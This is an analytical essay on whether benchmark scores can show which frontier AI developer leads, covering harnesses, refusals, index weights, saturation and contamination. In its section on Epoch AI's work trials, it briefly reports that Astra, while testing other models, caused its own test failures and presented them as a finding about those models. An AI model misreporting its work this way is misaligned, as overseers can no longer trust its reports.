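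Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark worked on the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, the company behind Claude Mythos. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described their method as "Scare, hype, release." *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* is milder, saying that Anthropic's caution may be justified but that the company had little to lose by creating a buzz while its model was ahead. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported the accusation by OpenAI's chief executive. Less than five months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

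A motive to exaggerate is a good reason not to take a company's word, but it does not show that the claim is false. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people might do with generated text, which nobody could check in advance. Anthropic's claims were about flaws in particular programs, which the programs' maintainers could confirm and fix. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Still, more than 99% of the flaws remained unfixed in April, so Anthropic could not publish the details, and outsiders had to take the total of "thousands" largely on trust.

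Outside testers confirmed part of the claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* later put it about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. However, the institute's simulated targets had very weak defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, but he still thought the model was "a big deal". In the same article, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, said many of his colleagues regarded it as "pretty much what was expected". Even if they are right, Anthropic could still have been ahead by making the expected advance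 first.

In its coverage of the Mythos announcement, The Decoder quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, who said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong or poor, until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Only Anthropic and a few partners had Mythos Preview then, so most of the better reports presumably came from publicly available models. His account makes Anthropic's warning about AI and security more credible, but it also suggests that other models were already good at finding flaws.

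## The view that public scores cannot say who is ahead

Sceptics of measurement think published scores can't show whether the companies are close, as Sacks inferred from close scores, or whether one has a large lead, as others argue from a few benchmarks where one model is far in front. Publishers test models under different conditions and rank them by different mixtures of tests, and a high score may be a poor guide to whether a model does useful work.

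### Harnesses, limits and instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and it scores better if it needs few actions compared with people. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the first score of 100%, which GPT-6.2 Astra achieved with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

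Anthropic's model leads by almost nine points on the standard harness, but comparing each model's highest score puts OpenAI's ahead by 21. Changing the harness moved one model's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models under equal conditions.

A harness can matter this much partly because it manages the model's memory. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to drop or summarise what came earlier. OpenAI says each summary may lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Its coding tool, Codex, now lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier text. A model that can look up what it tried 200 moves ago has an advantage over the same model working from a summary.

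Either harness is defensible. The standard one gives every model the same setup, though that setup may suit some models better than others. The adapted one is closer to what OpenAI's customers use, but its score also reflects the work of the engineers who built the harness. The higher score is more relevant to someone worried about what a model could be made to do. Comparing the two companies at their best would also require Fable's score in a harness adapted to Claude.

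The footnotes to OpenAI's September table for GPT-6 Astra list many smaller differences of this kind. On FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave Astra a message, similar to one in Codex, telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the test. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks, against 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. With scores this close, a message like this could easily change the order.

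Limits on time and length can have larger effects. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit development, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own two models, but says they are fast enough for this to make little difference. A limit mattered more on the newer exploit test, where Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. That test stops a model after 300 turns, and OpenAI calls Sol's score an artefact of the cut-off. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Using that score reduces Astra's improvement from 33.5 points to 27.5, which is still very large.

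Anthropic also adjusts tests. Its scores on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, come from a version with three modifications. For the OSWorld 2.0 scores in its system card, Anthropic used modified tasks and grading, so OpenAI's table gives Claude's results on the official settings instead.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, even without any obvious adjustment. OpenAI reports 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic reports 68.1% for it in the table published with Fable 5.2. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI reported the lower score for its own model.

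### Reasoning effort and cost

OpenAI reports the highest score that each model reached at any effort setting. This shows what a model can do at its best setting, but picking the highest of several noisy results also slightly overstates its ability. Suppose a model is equally good at four settings, and chance typically moves each score by two points. On average, the highest of the four scores will be about two points above the model's true level. The score of a rival tested at only one setting is not inflated in this way.

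Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured a related bias in *The Capability Frontier*. They ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks, then picked the best-scoring model for each question. This inflated the estimated accuracy by up to 8.7%, because some of the models picked had been lucky on those questions.

Higher effort settings don't always improve a model's score. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists each model at its best setting in each area of business, and in one area Gemini 4 Carbon's best setting is medium. So a reader can't assume that a model listed at medium effort would have scored better at a higher setting.

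A sceptic can also ask how much time and money a score took. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index with a score of 65, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). It produced 275 million tokens (pieces of text) over the nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models. O'Shei concludes that such a model suits overnight work better than work a person is waiting for. Its three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may justify the expense for a company with a very hard problem but be worth nothing to most others.

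Artificial Analysis publishes cost alongside score, which helps but no longer produces a single ranking. In its September index update, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Zhipu each had a model that no other model beat on both score and cost per task, so each company was ahead at some budget.

### Tests that a model refuses to take

OpenAI's table leaves Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three tests of biology and medicinal chemistry because they refuse most of the questions. The missing scores prevent a comparison between the companies on these tests, but they are not evidence that Claude is bad at biology, because Anthropic built Fable to be cautious in that field. On one of the tests, LifeSciBench, the table has scores only for OpenAI's models, with Astra at 60.3% and Sol at 59.9%.

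OpenAI handled refusals differently in other rows. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Claude Opus 5 answered when Anthropic's system blocked Fable 5.1, so the 58.1% listed for Fable is partly based on Opus 5's answers. On ExploitGym, OpenAI used scores from Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Zapier excluded the combination of Fable 5.1 and its substitute, Opus 5, from AutomationBench, calling it "not directly comparable".

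How a tester scores refusals can matter more than any real difference between models. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a test's questions correctly but refuses 60% of them, whatever their difficulty. If refusals count as failures, it scores 32%, which is what a customer gets from the model alone. If the tester counts only the questions the model attempted, it scores 80%, which reflects what it is capable of. If a weaker model with a success rate of 60% answers the refused questions, the pair scores 68%.

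This is a problem for anyone studying dangerous capabilities, because developers put the strongest safeguards on those subjects. Testing the less restricted version solves it, but outsiders then need the developer to give them access.

### Why indices disagree

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within two days of each other. Fable was well ahead on Artificial Analysis' index, while Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The following scores come from OpenAI, except for the ECI scores, which come from Lee, and the GDP.pdf scores, which come from Artificial Analysis.

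| Test or index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | Fable by 4.5 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | Astra by 2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | Astra by 9.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% | Fable by 7.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 64.6% | 52.6% | Astra by 12.0 |
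| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 33.2% | 26.2% | Astra by 7.0 |

Two honest testers could get opposite results by weighting the same scores differently. In a hypothetical index of only FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, Astra leads by 77.4 to 76.4 with equal weights. With 40% of the weight on FrontierMath and 60% on the exam, Fable leads by 74.1 to 73.4. The order changes when FrontierMath's weight falls below about 44%, and nobody can say which weighting is correct.

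The choice of tests matters even more than their weights. OpenAI's table has 15 rows that give both models' scores on an individual test of capability, and Astra leads in 14 of them. Averaging those rows would make Astra look far ahead, but OpenAI chose them, and the same table includes the independent index on which Fable leads by 4.5 points.

Epoch AI's index combines tests statistically instead of using fixed weights, but it still depends on which results it includes. Lee found Astra ahead in mathematics but behind in software, so an index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests would have favoured Fable. Overall scores also change after a model's release. By late October, Mantell and Stewart had Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, presumably because more results had come in.

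The gap on Artificial Analysis' index did not last either. On September 4, the day after OpenAI released Astra, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1 of the index with 4.2. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly all answered correctly, and added GDP.pdf and its own test of long office projects, AA-Briefcase. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) pointed out that comparisons were still repeating the old figures, although both models now scored 53. Artificial Analysis still listed Fable first, so its lead must have been too small to show in whole numbers.

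The update also increased Astra's lead over Sol, another OpenAI model, from 0.3 points to about four, although neither model had changed.

The way a test awards credit affects its influence on an index. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met 90.0% of them would pass 26% of the tasks, and one that met 91.7% would pass 33%. Those are roughly the pass rates of Fable and Astra, respectively, so Astra's seven-point lead could come from a difference of less than two points in the share of criteria met. Whether all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the lead depends on the work, since a contract summary with one wrong clause may be useless.

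Testers also disagree about which subjects matter. In GDPx, the benchmark that placed GPT-6.2 Astra first in November, Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. They chose 11 areas, including chip design, quantitative trading and AI research itself, where they expect the best models to make the most difference. They criticise benchmarks whose occupations are chosen by their share of the economy, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a frontier model. Their choice is reasonable, but it means GDPx and a benchmark of typical office work can rank models differently without either being wrong.

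A single score also doesn't show how different the models' mistakes are. Fowler and colleagues calculated how well a user would do who always knew which of 21 models to ask. On average, this would eliminate 54% of the errors made by the best single model on each benchmark. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond would rise from 94% to 99%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the models had to carry out whole tasks, errors would fall by only 14%. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and no real user could always choose the right one. Still, two models with the same average can be good at quite different questions, so it may be more useful to ask which is better at a particular task than which is ahead overall.

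### Whether scores predict useful work

The sceptics' most ambitious argument is that even a perfectly fair benchmark might measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued that it is "fundamentally flawed" to use benchmarks to forecast when AI will do people's jobs. Its main example was GDPval, an OpenAI test whose tasks came from 44 occupations and which hundreds of experts had worked to make realistic.

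*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons why benchmark scores don't reliably reflect usefulness. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones, not to compare them with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Trying to keep a benchmark difficult can also make it less realistic. Epoch AI notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less like actual work.

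Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results on the criteria it would apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

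Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average score of 65%, which does not mean they could do 65% of the jobs. Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted the models' work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

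The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The staff now partly automate that step.

In the November round that Hong reported, all six models failed, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. This result doesn't show which of the two leaders is better, because a model that nearly meets the standard gets the same fail as one that misses it badly.

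The October scores are more informative about differences between the leaders. Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI at the time, but its work was no better on average. Eleven tasks are too few, though, to show that the models were equal. If a model's score typically varies by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a real difference of several points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

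Some tests of real work do show a leader. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score when the test first came out was 2.5%, but some of the improvement since then may be due to the better supporting software (the harness) used with the newer models.

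Mowshowitz singled out Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that it could do tasks that earlier models could not. But he thought it no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and he preferred Opus for editing. Both judgements can be right, because a better model makes no difference on a task that the cheaper one already does well. How much a lead helps therefore depends on how hard the user's tasks are.

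Sceptics sometimes conclude more than these results support. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how much of a job a model can do, but they can still be a fair guide to which models are better. In Epoch AI's October test, the best closed models did well on well-defined tasks while open-weight models struggled even with those, which is the order one would expect from the benchmarks.

### What common harnesses and private tests can fix

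Independent testers can remove some of these problems by running every model themselves in the same way, so that developers no longer choose the instructions, time limits and rival models. Readers can also check developers' tables, such as the one in which Astra won 14 of 15 comparisons, against the results.

Even testers who want equal conditions don't always achieve them. Epoch AI tests models on Earthborne Rangers, a board game that takes many turns. Its harness shortens the record of the game when it gets too long, using the same setting for every model except the Fable series. When OpenAI compared how often models caused unintended harm while operating a computer, it put its own and its competitors' models in a generic harness, but each company's safeguards and computer-control tools still differed.

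Keeping a test's questions private makes it harder to train a model for that test. The data company Mercor compared scores on the public version of GDPval with scores on an extended version whose tasks it keeps private.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
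| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 had the lowest of these scores on the public test and the highest on the private one. The new tasks may be harder, which would explain why every model did worse, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why Fable lost only half as much as Gemini. Some developers may have trained for tasks like the public ones. Or the private tasks may happen to suit Fable, which outsiders can't easily check because they can't see the tasks. Mercor has a commercial reason to show that private data is valuable.

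Artificial Analysis has moved in the same direction. Private material made up 20% of its index in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2. In version 5.0, the tests it marks as private carry 60% of the weight. This makes it harder to train for the index, but readers have to trust the company about what more than half of the score measures.

None of these methods can settle how much mathematics should count compared with software, or whether a refusal is a failure. Close scores may also still come from tests the best models have nearly mastered. A tester can publish results for each subject separately and let readers apply their own weights. This is more honest than defending one ranking, but readers with different needs will then rank different models first.

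The disagreements are mostly about who is first, and much less about who is near the front. In early September, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI disagreed about the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, but both put the two companies ahead of Google. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 58.7 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' index, below both Astra and Fable 5.1. On the ECI it scored 157, nine points behind Fable 5.1 and twelve behind Astra on the October figures. A modest change in weights can reverse a lead of two points, but it is unlikely to reverse one of nine or twelve. The sceptics are right that public scores could not establish whether Anthropic or OpenAI had the better model that month, but the scores are better evidence that Google was behind both.

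## Whether close scores mean equal models or worn-out tests

Two models can get nearly the same score because they are about equally good, or because the test no longer separates them. Sacks read the close scores of 2025 as a sign that the models were about equally good. People who suspect a hidden lead reply that the popular tests have become too easy for the best models. Testers call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are so near the attainable maximum that it no longer separates models. A test can also fail to separate models because it is too hard.

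### How ability turns into a score

A standard model from educational testing links ability to score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

The score is the expected share of tasks that a model passes. Ability measures how good the model is at this kind of task, and difficulty is the ability at which a model would pass half the tasks. The constant *a* sets how steeply the score rises around that point, and exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, to the power *x*. Epoch AI's ECI uses a similar curve.

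Suppose *a* = 1, and two models have abilities of 1 and 2. The last column gives roughly how many tasks a test needs before the expected gap between their scores is as large as the 95% margin of error on that gap, if the two models' results are independent.

| Test | Difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 3 | 280 |
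| Well matched | 1.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24 | 30 |
| Very hard | 6 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 | 730 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but it looks tiny on the easy test and the very hard one. An extra 0.1 of ability adds 2.5 points around a score of 50%, but only half a point around 95%.

In principle, a reader can undo this by comparing odds (passes divided by failures) instead of scores, because the stronger model's odds are 2.7 times the weaker one's in all three rows. But odds are unreliable when scores are near 0% or 100%. One lucky guess can move a model from 98 right answers out of 100 to 99, which roughly doubles its odds.

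### The same models on easy and hard tests

OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra has scores for the same six models on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
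| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **3.4 points** | **38.8 points** |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the margin of error on the gap between first and last place is about 4.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself. GPQA scores therefore don't separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from the best models, but on Terminal-Bench it passed a third as many tasks as Astra.

The curve accounts for only part of this contrast. With *a* = 1, the spread on GPQA corresponds to 0.65 units of ability and the spread on Terminal-Bench to 1.76. If the two tests measured the same ability equally well, those numbers would be about the same. But answering a science question and finishing a long job on a computer are different skills, and Gemini 3.8 Flash may really be close to Astra at the first and far behind at the second. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026)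 points out that saturation isn't always a defect. If every model nearly aces a sound test, the models have mastered that task and are equal at it.

The ARC-AGI puzzles allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the table covers three generations of them. Claude Opus 5 trailed Astra by 1 point on ARC-AGI-1 (97.5% to 98.5%), 4.6 points on ARC-AGI-2, and almost 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap comes from the harness that OpenAI used for Astra, and that test also replaced static puzzles with games. Even so, nobody could have predicted the gap on ARC-AGI-3 from the scores on ARC-AGI-1.

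A saturated test can also understate a lead. Astra led Fable 5.1 by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4, but it solved nearly all the problems, so it might be further ahead on harder mathematics. The same applies to its 100% score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

### When the ceiling is below 100%

The curve above assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. But real tests contain questions with wrong answer keys or unfair grading, and a model that answers those correctly gets no credit. If 3% of GPQA Diamond's answers were wrong (a made-up figure), the ceiling would be 97%, and the estimated spread in ability between the six models would more than double, from 0.65 units to about 1.5.

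The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the usual test of coding. Its 500 tasks come from problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model reads a problem's description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

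OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains much of the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. In other tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

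That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% probably had closer to three points left to gain than 19. Any models good enough to score in that range would have had similar scores, whatever their differences. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found close scores among models released up to March. The top five on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other on that test but spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. This is weaker evidence of bunching than it looks, because choosing the top five on one test guarantees that their scores on it will be fairly close. The paper does show how quickly tests wear out, since Amin recommended GPQA as the test that still had room for higher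 scores, and almost no room was left six months later.

### How contamination pushes scores together

Models could score above the 84% limit on SWE-bench Verified because they had seen some of the answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

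Contamination means that a model was trained on a benchmark's tasks or answers. To gauge its extent, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

Contamination explains some close scores, because two models' scores move closer together when both have memorised the answers to the same tasks. Suppose one model can solve 50% of tasks without memorisation and another 70%, and both have memorised the answers to a random 40%. They score 70% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If one model has memorised more than the other, contamination can also create a false lead. For example, if the weaker model has memorised a random 60% of the answers and the stronger one 20%, the weaker model scores 80% and the stronger one 76%.

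Keeping the questions secret may help, but a private benchmark will still saturate eventually as models improve, even if no questions leak. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

### Asking for consistency

Testers can make an easy test harder without writing harder questions by requiring several correct answers in a row. If errors are independent, a model that answers 96% of questions correctly will get four in a row right 85% of the time, and one that answers 98% correctly will do so 92% of the time, so the gap between them grows from two points to seven.

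*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark that Google published in November. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they could solve every family. But when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 86%.

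The stricter score also spread the models out. The top five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best as GPT-6.2 Astra. With 136 families, chance would not usually produce a 12-point difference. The fifth model failed two and a half times as many families as Astra, although the two were at most two points apart on single tries.

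This is good evidence that models with near-perfect scores can still differ in reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. It doesn't show that these models get easy questions in general wrong one time in seven, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from the spring had got wrong at least once. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam's ranking may not hold for text-only work.

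### GDPx and the opposite problem

GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks, left much room for higher scores when it appeared at the start of November. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. The lowest of the 13 models listed, GLM 5.3, scored 2.7%. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

Scores span 9.3 points on GDPx and 38.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The GDPx scores are near the bottom of the curve, where the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in score. With *a* = 1, the GDPx spread corresponds to 1.6 units of ability, almost as much as the 1.76 on Terminal-Bench. Opus 5.5 completed more than four times as many GDPx tasks as GLM 5.3.

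The test was less successful at separating the leaders. Seven models were within four points of first place, but with 206 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between scores of 12% and 8% is nearly six points. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the finance and legal tasks were so hard that virtually every model scored zero on them. This floor effect hides differences between models, just as saturation does when every model answers correctly. Refusals in cybersecurity, biology and alignment also lowered some models' totals.

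By November 26, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% on the new test and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was still at 10.9%. Astra's lead over Carbon is now larger than the margin of error, so the new test has revealed a real gap between OpenAI and Google. Astra's lead over Fable is within the margin of error. For one of their comparisons, Kan and colleagues switched to partial credit in finance and law, which can separate models that all fail to finish a task.

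### Near-ties on tests with room to spare

If saturation caused all the clustering, scores would spread out on harder tests, and sometimes they do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, a gap of 4.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. Moving away from the ceiling would by itself widen the gap to only about five points, so the new tasks probably require abilities that the old ones hardly tested.

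But many near-ties remain on tests that no model has come close to mastering. The table adds figures from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* pages to those from OpenAI and Terminal-Bench. Chartography tests how well models read professional charts, and the others test coding or work on a computer.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% | Claude Opus 5, 73.7% |
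| Chartography | Gemini 4 Argon, 71.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 71.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% | Claude Opus 5, 53.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 34.4% | Claude Fable 5, 33.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 21.1% |
| SWE-bench CLI | Claude Opus 5.5, 16.6% | Gemini 4 Argon, 16.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 14.5% |

Scores on FrontierCode are in the middle of the scale, where a difference in ability should be easiest to see. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored ten points below the leaders there, so the test can separate models. Chartography is similar, with GPT-6 Sol 18 points behind the leader. When a test clearly separates the weaker models but the leaders score about the same, the most likely explanation is that the leaders are about equally good at what it measures.

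Some pairs also stay close when testers replace an easy test with a hard one. On *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. On version 4.0, OpenAI's table showed Astra two points ahead. Artificial Analysis then added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a new private test of office automation to its index, and the two models were still tied at 53 points.

These near-ties support Sacks's reading for the models and skills concerned, but less firmly than the small gaps suggest. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, so the 0.6-point difference between Sol and Fable 5 has a margin of error of about 15 points. The two models could be equal, or either could have a large lead. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored 2.6 points lower than its predecessor, Fable 5. Unless Anthropic made the newer model worse at coding, chance or test settings can move these scores by a few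 points, so a three-way tie to within 0.2 points is partly luck.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated only if those models are also near the highest attainable score. They report that 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied show high or very high saturation. This does not prove that half of all close scores come from worn-out tests.

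Their index does not show that. It is

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. *S* is close to 1 when the scores are close together, and 0.7 or above counts as high. The formula doesn't measure the distance to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models bunched at 40% can therefore get the same rating as five bunched at 95%, so the count of 29 mixes benchmarks near their ceiling with benchmarks where progress has stalled below it.

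The index also treats a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. For a test of 500 questions with scores around 80%, a spread of up to seven points then counts as high saturation, compared with 1.5 points under the usual standard error. Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice and found that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The figure of 29 is therefore a rough count of benchmarks on which the leading models score close together, and it doesn't show why their scores are close.

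People sometimes use "saturated" just as loosely. Kan and colleagues, for example, apply it to Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* results now show Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, a spread of about two tasks. But the top model still fails about a third of the tasks. Unless most of those are faulty, scores can rise much further, and the benchmark is at most stagnated.

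### A test that could settle it

To distinguish equal models from worn-out questions, a benchmark would need tasks on which the leading models succeed about half the time, and many more of them than most current benchmarks have. If two models score around 50%, a five-point gap exceeds the margin of error only if the benchmark has at least about 770 tasks, nearly twelve times as many as Terminal-Bench 4.0. Comparing the models task by task reduces the number of tasks needed. If exactly one model succeeds on 20% of the tasks and both get the same result on the rest, about 300 are enough.

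Showing that two models are equal is harder than showing that one is better, because a small test can produce a tie by missing a real difference. Testers should decide beforehand how small a gap counts as equality. If they choose three percentage points, and the models get different results on 20% of the tasks, they need about 850 tasks to rule out a larger gap, even if the two scores are identical.

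The tasks should be new, private and written after the models' training data ended. People who didn't write them should check that correct solutions pass, which would also give an estimate of the highest achievable score. Including a few older models that everyone agrees are weaker would show whether the test can detect a difference. Repeated attempts and close variants of the tasks, as in Humanity's First Exam, would show whether models with equal average scores are equally reliable.

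If a new test showed the leading models far apart on a skill where the older tests had them level, the older tests were worn out. If the models stayed within three points of each other, they would be equal for practical purposes at that skill, though perhaps not at any other. Building such a test would take a lot of work. SemiAnalysis needed 14 specialist partners to produce the 206 tasks in GDPx. The best score on GDPx rose from 12% to 19% within a month.

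## How many months separate the leading models

Dividing a model's lead in points by the monthly rise in scores gives the lead in months. Epoch AI's composite index, the ECI, suits this conversion better than any single benchmark because it has no maximum score and Epoch AI publishes an error margin for each model.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs results from only a few of them to be included, so a plain average would favour models tested on easier benchmarks. Epoch AI instead estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using an S-shaped curve that links ability to score.

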